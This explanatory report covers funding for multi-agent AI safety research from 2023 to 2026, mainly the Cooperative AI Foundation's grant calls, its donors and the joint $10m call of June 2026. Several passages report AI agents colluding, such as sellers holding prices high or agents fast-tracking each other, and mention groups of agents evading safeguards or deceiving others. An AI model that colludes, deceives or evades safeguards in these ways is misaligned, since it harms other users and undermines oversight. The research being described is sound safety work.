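# Grants and funding calls for multi-agent AI safety research, 2023 to 2026

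## Multi-agent AI safety and who paid for it before 2023

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harms that come from several AI systems interacting, even where each system is safe alone. It covers software agents that trade, negotiate, share resources or drive on the same road. The larger neighbouring field of AI alignment studies whether a single system does what its developers and users intend. The few funders of multi-agent safety are one charity that exists for the purpose, some private donors and government agencies, and AI companies. Before 2023 most of the grant money on record went to game theory, with a little for training simple agents in simulated worlds. Since then funders have turned toward experiments with agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

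### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A company that runs ten agents on one task is the principal for all ten. A marketplace to which every shopper sends an agent is a multi-principal setting, where agents serve people who want different things.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate. Agents with partly different goals can fall into conflict, defined broadly as any outcome that could be made better for someone without making anyone else worse off. Agents that ought to compete, such as rival sellers, can collude. The paper leaves out risks that a single system would pose in much the same way, which is a good test of what belongs to the field.

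Their driving experiment shows the simplest failure. They trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%), even though each was following a valid rule. The experimenters created the conflict on purpose, so this rate does not predict how often models would fail on real roads.

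Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. But more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents do damage by pursuing their goals competently.

Two fishing companies could each use an AI agent to decide how much to catch in shared waters. The payoffs below, with company A's listed first, come from a prisoner's dilemma that Affonso (2026) gave to 25 language models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

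| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A earns 3 by holding back too and 5 by overfishing. If B overfishes, A earns 0 by holding back and 1 by overfishing. Overfishing earns A more in both cases. The same is true for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Neither agent has malfunctioned. Making A more faithful to its owner changes nothing, and making only A more generous leaves its owner with 0. A rule that binds both agents would help, such as a fine of more than 2 for overfishing, since 5 minus the fine is less than 3 and 1 minus the fine is less than 0. But somebody needs the authority to fine both companies, and there may be no such authority over agents with different principals. Economists call this a mixed-motive game because the players share an interest in saving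 the fish but disagree about who gets to catch them.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call the relation between an agent and its principal "vertical" and the relation among several principals "horizontal". Alignment research mostly studies the vertical relation. Cooperative AI, the name they proposed for their field, takes everyone's preferences as given and studies how people and machines whose interests partly differ can still benefit one another. *Institutional AI* (2026) states that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default."

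Limited experimental evidence supports this. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models play sellers, planners and users of shared computers. Sellers drifted into keeping prices high with no explicit channel for agreeing to do so. In a queue for cheap computing time, pairs of agents could end up fast-tracking each other while the rest waited. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed to stop the behaviour while the rules still made it profitable. Because the experimenters wrote those rules, the results show that the mechanism works with real models, but not how common it is in deployed systems.

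### Equations, trained players and language models

Game theory is the oldest way to study such situations, and it requires little more than the theorist's time. The theorist writes down the players, their options and their payoffs, then solves for an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing course alone. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) contains a typical case, which can be solved without running an AI model. Four players each draw up to 30 tokens from a common pool, and the reward per token falls steadily as the total rises. Self-interested players settle at about 18.4 tokens each, while the group would do best at about 11.5. The paper's figures imply that each player's payoff is roughly 8.5 in equilibrium and 13.2 at the group's best.

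The answer holds only for players who fit the assumptions, and AI agents may not. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, argues in his profile at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike human strategists, and that many of our intuitions about games then fail. For example, an agent that faces its own copy in the fishing game might reason that the copy will make the same choice, so only the outcomes 3, 3 and 1, 1 are possible and it should hold back. Decision theorists disagree about whether that argument is sound, and the argument rarely matters for human players.

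Multi-agent reinforcement learning uses trained agents in place of the theorist's equations. Several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared simulated world, usually without language. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), was an early and influential example. They objected that the prisoner's dilemma treats cooperation as a single act, whereas in real life it is a way of behaving over time. So they built two small games, one about gathering fruit and one about wolves hunting in a pack, and let each agent learn with its own neural network. Competition over shared resources led to conflict, and the agents learned different behavior depending on how plentiful those resources were.

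Researchers still work this way. In *SocialJax* (2025), Guo, Shi and colleagues rebuilt a set of such games on faster software because the older ones needed so much computing power. It is less clear whether the lessons carry over to language models. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that methods for teaching agents to reward one another's cooperation had not really transferred to language-model agents.

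A language-model agent is a large language model with tools, memory and a goal, so that it can act over many steps. Researchers can put several ready-made agents into the same situation. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with GovSim, a testbed, or controlled environment for watching agents interact and comparing methods. In one GovSim scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each tries to take 12, the lake drops to 40 tons in the first month and recovers to 80, then drops to 20 in the second and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 are left.

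The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Several smaller models used it up in the first month. Letting the agents talk cut overuse by 21%.

Those scores are now out of date. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), newer models that reasoned accurately about a shared pool mostly sustained it, while o4-mini, the one less accurate model, did not last as long. Researchers have moved on to harder questions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents write their own fishing laws as computer code and vote on them. Self-government raised the rate at which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five.

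Skill at such games is a cooperative capability, and systems with similar capabilities can differ in propensity, meaning what they tend to do. Affonso found the 25 models close together on coordination and strategic reasoning, but their rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time. Theory predicts no cooperation when players know the game will last ten rounds. Nobody can punish a betrayal in round ten, so players have no reason to cooperate then, which removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for much of the game but never in the final round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round.

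A theorist could not have derived those figures from the payoffs. They also go out of date quickly. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models, and was back up to 48.4% with the larger GPT-5.4. A funder can pay for a theorem, which lasts but may not describe any real system, or for an experiment on real systems, some of which will be out of service before the grant ends.

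### The money before 2023

Companies paid for much of the early work through salaries. The 2017 study with the fruit and wolf games had five authors, all of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had eight, seven of them at DeepMind. In that paper, Dafoe and colleagues called for more of this work. They argued that AI researchers had spent too much effort on contests such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Using keywords as a rough guide, they estimated that 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

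The argument reached a wider audience on 4 May 2021 in a commentary in *Nature*. The commentary said that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). It also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with an initial commitment of $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The foundation is the field's main dedicated charity, and four of the six people who wrote the commentary now sit on its board of trustees.

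The donor has changed its name twice, so one gift can easily be counted as two or three. According to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, the Center dates from 2019, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and held about $200 million at the time. It is now Macroscopic Ventures, and the Cooperative AI Foundation credits the $15 million to it under that name. The donor's stated aim in 2021 was to improve the quality of life of future generations, and its goals now include reducing existential risks from conflict. One of its grantmakers, Jesse Clifton, is also a trustee of the foundation.

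The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research meant to raise the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit. It defines cooperative intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and it counts both today's systems and those of the next 10 to 20 years as advanced AI. It funds only projects that would probably not happen without its help. The foundation has since warned that an agent that understands others well can also deceive them, and that an agent able to make binding promises can also make binding threats. It therefore looks for work that advances the helpful skills faster than the dangerous ones.

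The Cooperative AI Foundation's first two grants went to university laboratories. Its *Announcements* page reports $500,000 for Conitzer's new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which aims to develop game theory suited to autonomous AI agents. The foundation's donor gave the laboratory another $3 million directly. The other grant was $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford, which works on multi-agent learning. The foundation's later award list gives the amount as £166,370, so readers could count this grant twice too.

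These grants gave $3.5 million to game theory and $0.2 million to reinforcement learning, with nothing specifically for language-model agents. The ratio exaggerates the preference for theory, since the larger sum founded a laboratory and the smaller paid for a postdoctoral researcher. Theory also made sense at the time because there was little to experiment on. Conitzer remarked in Carnegie Mellon University's 2022 notice *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* that there were not yet many situations in which independent AI systems interacted.

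The two grants used less than 5% of the $15 million, and the next entry on the foundation's list starts in 2023. Some of the money in the foundation's later calls may therefore have come from the 2021 commitment rather than from a new donor.

### Calls, award lists and studies

A call for proposals is a funder's public invitation to apply, with its scope, rules and budget. It shows what the funder intends to support. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, from June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners offered "up to $10m" for research on large populations of interacting agents. How much they award, and for what, depends on who applies and which applications the reviewers favor.

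An award list, a funder's published record of its grants, is evidence of money spent, or at least promised over several years. These lists vary greatly in detail. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives each grant's recipient, sum, years and purpose, with space for its results. It warns that recent grants may be missing, and the version of 19 December 2024 cannot settle anything about 2025. Good Ventures, a large philanthropic foundation, gives a title, date and sum on its list of grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". One entry is "Avoiding Encoded Reasoning in LLMs", for $244,614. Readers cannot tell from this entry whether the work involves one model or several.

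Linking a study to a particular grant takes care. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Max Kleiman-Weiner, a lead author on the GovSim paper, a grant running from 2024 to 2026 to develop GovSim and similar environments. The paper came out in April 2024, so the grant more likely paid for later work than for the paper's fishery result, though the dates alone don't prove this.

Few funders publish their calls, their awards and the resulting studies. DeepMind's early work on cooperation is recorded only in its studies, because the researchers were employees and needed no call or award. The donor's $3 million for Conitzer's laboratory is public because the university and the foundation announced it, but neither announcement mentions an open competition.

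## Calls for proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation committed £1,811,577 to new research grants, well over its target of $1.18 million. The money went to researchers at universities including Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley and Bonn, according to the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). The foundation also rebuilt its grantmaking that year, and in December it opened a call for proposals to applicants worldwide. It expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024, "depending on the availability of high quality proposals", but awarded £657,000.

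### The broad call of 2024

The call went up on 8 December 2023, the posting date in DevelopmentAid's *Call for Proposals* (2023). Applicants could choose among four deadlines between January and October 2024. Vota (2024), in *Apply Now*, gave four examples of the questions it covered:

- How can researchers evaluate the properties of AI systems, such as large language models, that matter for cooperation?
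- Do the special properties of AI systems, such as transparency or replicability, affect cooperation?
- Which techniques for using AI to help humans cooperate would work at a large scale?
- Which ways of shaping the training and interactions of AI systems lead to more cooperation, or less?

The listed questions suit many kinds of researchers who work on cooperation and AI. The question about transparency and replicability suits game theorists because software, unlike people, can show a rival its code or interact with an exact copy of itself. The question about evaluating language models needs experiments. The one about training could suit a theorist or someone who trains agents in simulated environments.

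The Cooperative AI Foundation kept its funding broad on purpose, arguing in its strategy for 2024 that such a young field needed "a broad portfolio of activities" before anyone made bolder bets. Its grants up to then had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. Universities could add no more than 10% for overhead, such as buildings and administration.

### Three grants from about 350 applications

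The Cooperative AI Foundation received just over 350 applications over the four rounds and funded three, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). It also asked two other applicants to revise projects worth about £170,000 in total.

That December, Cecilia Elena Tilli, the Cooperative AI Foundation's associate director for research and grants, reviewed the year in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. The three grants had used less than half of the grantmaking budget. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and many of the others did not match the foundation's priorities. Of the three funded proposals, one had already gone through a revision, and the foundation attached conditions to the other two.

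The foundation's reserves grew from £2.08 million to £2.72 million during 2024, while its reserves policy required only about £150,000. Most of its income that year was a $3.0 million instalment of an $11.4 million, four-year commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. The previous year's accounts list a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures, the donor's former name. The two sums were about equal at the exchange rate of the time, so they are almost certainly the same gift, which may be part of the $15 million promised in 2021.

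Reviewing the applications was expensive, and the foundation had to hire contractors to keep up. Staff screened the applications, outside experts reviewed the better ones, a committee of senior researchers made recommendations, and the trustees approved them. The foundation also sent detailed comments to many rejected applicants, who often took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance of being funded.

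### Two stages instead of one

In 2024 every applicant wrote a full proposal, and most got comments only with the decision. For 2025 the foundation asked for a pre-proposal of up to two pages. Reviewers would pick a small number of these and comment on them. The chosen applicants would then write a full proposal and receive more comments, which they could reply to and use to revise the proposal before the final decision. To make time for this, the foundation cut its calls from four rounds a year to two. It also moved the final recommendations from outside advisers to its own staff.

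Tilli expected to cut the effort spent on early screening by about 40%. She accepted that reviewers would reject some good ideas by mistake, even though the foundation could not find enough good proposals. She argued that exceptional proposals are easy to spot, and that reviewers would do more good by helping strong applicants fix flaws in their proposals. This seems right, since all three 2024 winners had needed changes. The new screening disadvantages applicants with unusual ideas, who get two pages to explain them and usually no reasons if they fail.

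The foundation also added an early-career track for people within about two or three years of finishing a doctorate. They could apply for up to £100,000 for a project of up to 12 months, carried out mainly by one person. Reviewers would consider both the value of the project and how much the grant would help a promising researcher's career.

### A confusing call or a small field

Tilli blamed the many irrelevant proposals on "a failure in communication on our part". This is easy to believe given how the call spread online. Vota listed it on ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, under a headline offering "GBP 150,000 Artificial Intelligence Research Grants", though that figure was the median grant. None of the seven reader comments mentions cooperation, and most ask to take part. In *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, written for the 2025 call, the Cooperative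 AI Foundation complained of many out-of-scope applications about healthcare and agriculture, which are common subjects in development work.

But a confusing call mainly explains the large number of bad applications. Hundreds of irrelevant proposals waste reviewers' time without stopping anyone from sending a good one. Poor communication would leave money unspent only if researchers with suitable projects missed the call or decided that it was not for them. That probably happened in some cases, since Tilli described the foundation's outreach as limited.

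A shortage of researchers better explains other facts. Several applicants with promising proposals received feedback and encouragement with their rejections but did not apply again, even though they knew better than most what the foundation wanted. The foundation also wrote in its 2024 strategy that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity had gone into studying interactions between AI systems.

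The Cooperative AI Foundation launched its first PhD fellowship in autumn 2024. It referred applicants to the research priorities at the end of the grant call for examples of suitable topics, so fellowship and grant applicants had much the same description of the field. At the first assessment, reviewers found about 45 of the 150 fellowship applications (30%) relevant and of high quality. The foundation offered places to 16 applicants, eight of them with full funding. These rates are not directly comparable with those for grants, because a student's two-page plan does not have to meet the same standard as a £200,000 project. Still, the description was evidently clear enough for students who cared about the subject, and much of the interest in the field may have come from people too junior to lead a large project.

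The 2023 grants may also have reduced the number of senior applicants, because researchers who had just won money had less reason to apply. The overhead cap could have put off others. In its notice *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, Caltech told its researchers to arrange with their division to cover the university's required overhead.

The 2025 round partly tests whether poor communication or a small field was the problem. The foundation rewrote its description of the scope, while the number of researchers in the field cannot have changed much in a few months. On 22 July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) reported that it had made four grants that year that it had not yet published, compared with three in all four rounds of 2024. However, two of the four may be the revised projects left over from 2024. The two-stage process also began at the same time as the clearer scope, so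 nobody can separate their effects. Poor communication probably explains most of the rejections, and the small number of researchers probably explains most of the unspent money.

### What the foundation asked for in 2025

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* call allowed projects of up to two years and set no maximum budget. Each proposal had to fit at least one listed research area. Pre-proposals were due on 18 January 2025, and the foundation expected to make final decisions by May.

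Caltech's notice lists eight research areas. The foundation's page on networks of agents lists six under "Priority Research Areas". That list omits collusion and multi-agent security, but the foundation described those two in the same format, so there were probably six priority areas and two lesser ones. The foundation gave special priority to cooperation-relevant capabilities and cooperation-relevant propensities. The table summarises seven areas, and the eighth covered transparency and information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another does not.

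| Research area | Work the foundation wanted | Work it was unlikely to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (high priority) | Definitions, tests and causes of what AI systems can do in dealing with others | Studies of causes with no general conclusion |
| Propensities (high priority) | Definitions, tests and causes of what AI systems tend to do | Studies of causes with no general conclusion |
| Incentives for AI agents | Rewards, penalties and contracts that work on selfish agents | Agents that share rewards |
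| AI that helps humans cooperate | Tools for negotiation and group decisions where interests conflict | Text summaries, most chatbots, self-driving cars |
| Networks of agents | Unstable dynamics, shared weaknesses, goals that emerge in groups | Results that would not carry over to large, advanced systems |
| Collusion | Detection, prevention and an ambitious benchmark | Correlations found in a single setting |
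| Multi-agent security | Weaknesses that single agents do not have | Work with large commercial value |

Across the whole list, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* limited its interest to mixed-motive settings and ruled out methods that need control over how every agent is designed or trained. If one company owned every fishing boat on a lake, it could avoid a dilemma by telling all its agents to maximise the total catch over the years, but the problem is harder when the boats have several owners. The foundation also turned away work on aligning one agent with one person, even though that technically involves two parties.

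In *Multi-Agent Security*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asked whether several AI systems together could get past safeguards that work on each of them separately.

### Capability, propensity and the agent that always cooperates

In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguished what a system can do from what it tends to do. The same skill can help an agent make a deal or tell a lie, so the foundation favoured definitions and tests that separate a capability's desirable uses from its undesirable ones.

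A propensity can also help or harm cooperation depending on the situation. Readiness to punish, for example, can deter cheating or start a feud. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* includes examples of propensities such as caring about a particular idea of fairness, seeking influence over other agents, vengefulness and spite.

The forum post *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* argues for studying these ingredients separately. It recommends two kinds of work: finding out how a property of agents affects what happens when they interact, and testing whether a given agent has that property. As an example of the first, it cites GovSim, the simulated fishery, where agents that considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did used the resource more sustainably. Testing other models for that habit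 could then help predict their behaviour in unrelated situations, whereas a cooperation rate from one prisoner's dilemma is much harder to generalise.

The foundation wanted agents that were more than nice. It warned that hardly anyone would deploy an agent that others can exploit, such as one that always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two fishing companies play their game for ten seasons, and company A's agent always holds back while company B overfishes. B earns 5 a season, or 50 in all, and A earns nothing. B would have earned only 3 a season, or 30 in all, by cooperating, so A's cooperation rewards the overfishing that leaves A with nothing.

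Suppose A's agent holds back in the first season and afterwards copies whatever B did the season before. If B overfishes every season, it earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the other nine seasons, for a total of 14, while A earns 9. B would earn 30 by holding back throughout. Against a partner that always holds back, the copying agent and the generous agent both earn 30, so a test with only friendly partners could not distinguish them. A useful test of propensities therefore has to include opponents that try to take advantage of the agent.

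The foundation also expected to fund studies of how a capability or propensity arises only if they aimed at "general conclusions about causal relationships". Comparing models already on the market would not settle, for example, whether training on records of hard bargaining makes a language model vengeful, because the models differ in size, data and much else. In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, GPT-5 Nano cooperates far less than Claude Opus 4.6, but the comparison does not show why.

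It would be better to train copies of one model, some with the bargaining records and some without, and repeat the experiment with other models and other measures of vengefulness. This costs more than a survey and is difficult with commercial models, whose training the researcher does not control. The Cooperative AI Foundation applied much the same standard in *Collusion*, so a proposal to show a link between a condition and collusion in only one setting was unlikely to win a grant.

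### How far this was a turn from theory

The two high-priority areas contain seven kinds of work. For six of them, the foundation asked for both theoretical and empirical work. The seventh, on whether a propensity survives further optimisation, does not specify a method. Experiments could use foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) or multi-agent reinforcement learning. According to the guidelines, "it is not required for proposals to directly make use of LLMs".

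The foundation gave analyses that make "very restrictive assumptions and are unlikely to generalise" as an example of less relevant work. Theorists could still use simplified models, but they had to explain why their results should apply to advanced agents in complex settings. For example, an applicant with a result like the one about four players and a common pool of tokens would have to explain why language models would calculate their best moves correctly, or what changes if they do not.

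This warning probably predates 2025. The fellowship notice with a deadline of 14 October 2024 has the same sentence, but that page mentions January 2026, so it was edited later. The 2025 call repeats the grant range and median that Vota reported in July 2024, which suggests that the foundation reused much of its earlier text.

The foundation was stricter about reinforcement learning proposals. It said it had rejected many of them because the results seemed unlikely to generalise or scale. Applicants now had to justify training agents from scratch instead of starting from pre-trained models, for example because little human data existed for the problem. In practice this favours language models, which have already learned from a large amount of human writing.

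The foundation's competitions also shifted from reinforcement learning to language-model agents. In 2023 it ran the Melting Pot Contest with Google DeepMind and MIT, in which entrants built agents using multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its 2024 competition, the Concordia Contest, used language-model agents in text-based worlds similar to tabletop role-playing games and drew 878 submissions from 197 participants.

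*Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* was the Cooperative AI Foundation's research area closest to classical game theory. The foundation was especially interested in methods that produce good results if everyone adopts them, leave nobody with a reason to abandon them, and still work when some agents ignore them. Theorists have studied such conditions for decades. The foundation also asked researchers to scale up existing techniques to language-model agents, including opponent-shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions partly to influence how another agent learns. Auctions, a standard subject for economists who design rules for selfish players, were not a priority.

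The clearest change was the greater emphasis on evaluation, which had been one of Vota's four example questions in 2024 and now dominated both high-priority areas. The foundation wanted ways to measure the capabilities and propensities of the most advanced AI systems. Finding out how vengeful a particular model is, for example, requires experiments as well as a theoretical definition of vengefulness.

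"Neglectedness" was one of the five criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria*. Under it, reviewers marked down projects with commercial potential, because others might well pay for them. Companies that sell AI agents, for example, have their own reasons to test how well those agents bargain, so a theoretical project with no obvious customer could beat an experiment that a company would run anyway. The award lists are better evidence than the criteria of which applicants won.

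### The gap before June 2026

Tilli had planned two rounds a year, and the Cooperative AI Foundation described the January deadline as its first of 2025, but there seems to have been no second. On 22 July 2025 the foundation said it would announce new grant applications "in the near future". The call it opened that autumn was for PhD fellowships. The notice, *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th*, referred applicants to the 2025 grants call for examples of topics, so that call was evidently still the latest. The foundation continued to list the 2025 call as closed on its grants page, with no later round of its own.

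The Cooperative AI Foundation's next open call for research came in June 2026, jointly with other funders, about 17 months after the January 2025 deadline. The foundation could have privately invited a few researchers to apply in the meantime without leaving a public record. A lack of technical staff is a likely reason for the delay, since Tilli had warned that it would hold the programme back in the first half of 2025. The early-career track, a response to the shortage of fundable proposals, appears to have opened only once in that time.

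## The joint call of June 2026 for research on large populations of agents

On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of AI agents with different owners. The maximum is more than ten times what the foundation awarded in 2024. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; Google DeepMind; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which joined as a supporter.

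Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects, over one or two years. The full $10 million would fund ten projects at the $1 million maximum. Applications closed on 8 August, although the Cooperative AI Foundation gave the date as 9 August in its announcement.

Schmidt Sciences runs the call. Companies can join a project but not lead one, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress.

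Neither the foundation nor Google DeepMind gave each partner's share of the money in its announcement. Schmidt Sciences linked the call to its programmes on trustworthy AI and on AI agents, and Google DeepMind linked it to ARIA's Scaling Trust programme. The foundation had £2.72 million in reserves at the end of 2024. Some of the $10 million may therefore come from existing budgets, and nobody outside the five organisations can tell how much is new.

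No awards were public by early December 2026. The partners had promised decisions in autumn, which by the calendar lasts until 21 December, so they were not yet late. In September, Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presented early results from GlossoGen, an open platform for studying how communication evolves in populations of agents. That work came from a separate pilot programme and should not be counted toward the call's $10 million.

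### The partners' reasons

The partners gave three reasons for the call. One was that they saw the first signs of agents from many organisations dealing with one another on shared digital infrastructure. They considered this more complicated than the situation today, in which most groups of agents work for a single company that can change or switch off any of them.

Google DeepMind said in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that most safety evaluations look at models in isolation, so they miss new collective behaviour, which can emerge suddenly.

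A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose every agent that believes a false message forwards it to ten others, each of which has an 8% chance of believing it. Each believer creates 0.8 new believers on average, so the rumour dies out after about five agents have believed it. At 12%, each believer creates 1.2 new ones on average, and in a large population the rumour can keep growing. Someone testing a single model might consider 8% and 12% equally acceptable. The test is still useful because predicting the rumour's course requires that probability, but it also requires knowing how many others each agent talks to.

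Anderson (2026) argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, on the foundation's site, that three prominent real incidents in the past year had involved groups of agents in important ways, and that safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups.

The third reason is that markets will solve some of these problems but not others. A company whose own ten agents get in each other's way loses its own money, so it will pay to fix them. In the fishing game from the start of this report, company A gains 2 by overfishing while B holds back, and B loses 3. The fleet is worse off, but A has no reason to pay for research that would stop the overfishing. Shared knowledge has a similar problem. Every company would benefit from a good public testbed, even those that paid nothing for it, so each would rather let a rival build it.

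The argument is weaker where one business runs the platform where agents meet. An online marketplace loses customers if its sellers cheat, and marketplaces built seller ratings without charitable funding. The strongest candidates for charitable money are problems that span several platforms, where no single operator bears most of the losses.

The partners made this argument a condition of funding. Under "philanthropic fit", reviewers ask whether there is a clear market, coordination or incentive failure that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. The foundation's 2025 criterion, neglectedness, concerned how likely very similar work was to happen soon anyway. An applicant with an obscure topic could do well on that criterion just because nobody else was interested, but in 2026 the same applicant also needs to explain why companies would leave the problem unsolved.

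### Two of the reports behind the agenda

The partners named three inspirations for the call. One is the programme thesis for Scaling Trust, ARIA's government programme on secure agreements between agents. The other two are a broad survey of risks and a hypothesis about how very capable AI might first appear.

The survey is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the foundation's report of February 2025, by 44 authors. Besides the three ways in which groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion), Hammond and colleagues describe seven risk factors that can bring those failures about:

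- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that another does not.
- **Network effects:** a small change in some agents, or in who talks to whom, changes the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** competition or training favours agents with bad habits.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents keep reacting to one another in a feedback loop.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make promises that others believe.
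- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups create new kinds of attack and new weaknesses.

These factors are largely independent of the agents' goals. The same private information can make two agents miscoordinate if they share a goal, or lead to conflict if their goals differ.

Hammond and colleagues recommend new tests for groups of agents, new methods of prevention, and more help from fields that have dealt with similar problems, such as financial regulation. They say researchers had neglected the subject because advanced multi-agent systems were still rare and single agents already posed plenty of unsolved problems. With so few such systems to study, a survey like this can establish that a failure is possible, often with an example from finance or a small experiment, but it has little data on how often deployed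 agents would fail that way.

The other report, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It argues that safety researchers have mostly assumed that AGI will arrive as one system, and asks them to take seriously a "patchwork" alternative, in which general ability first appears in a group of narrower agents with complementary skills. For example, one agent might be able to draft contracts, another to move money and a third to write software. None of them could run a company alone, but the three together might, and testing each one separately would not reveal this.

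They propose to contain this risk with "sandbox economies", controlled markets in which agents trade with one another under rules, with audits, reputations and human oversight. The sandboxes can be sealed or partly open. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that researchers can experiment in a sealed sandbox without affecting anyone's real money, whereas a fully open one that arises spontaneously amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary human economy. This will happen by default if nobody designs an alternative.

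The patchwork hypothesis could easily be wrong, since single models have become very capable and one of them might reach general ability before any group of specialists does. But the case for the call does not depend on the hypothesis, because ordinary agents can already collude or deplete a shared resource.

A harder problem for the sandbox proposal is who will run the market. The partners excluded solutions in which one party governs and controls all the agents. A market operator who sets rules but leaves control of the agents to their owners is probably acceptable, because the partners also asked for mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested players to good results. However, the partners did not distinguish very sharply between setting the rules and controlling the agents.

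### Four research clusters

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full text of the agenda, divides the research into four clusters: testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight.

**Testbeds** come first because nobody can compare results on the other topics without them. For example, one team might report that its method halves collusion among ten sellers, while another reports that its method reduces it by a third among fifty sellers that use a different language model. Nobody can tell which method is better until both teams test them in the same market.

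The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* (2025) had already announced plans for a shared set of tests and discouraged applicants from duplicating it.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a testbed should hold a realistic number of agents, reproduce how the most advanced ones behave, contain any dangerous behaviour, and let other researchers repeat the experiment. Its builders should also be able to say under which real-world conditions the results would hold. These requirements conflict. For example, companies update and withdraw their models, so an experiment on the best commercial model may be impossible to repeat a year later.

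Scale and realism also conflict. A single run with a thousand agents taking 200 steps each needs 200,000 calls to a language model, and a careful experiment needs many runs. So one question in this cluster is whether smaller models trained to imitate the most advanced ones can replace them in these experiments.

In GovSim, the simulated fishery, several smaller models ran out of fish much sooner than GPT-4o. A simulation that substitutes small models for the real agents could therefore collapse when the real population would not. Models trained to imitate the real agents should do better, but researchers would have to compare the behaviour of whole groups, because a small difference between individuals can become a large difference between populations, as in the rumour example.

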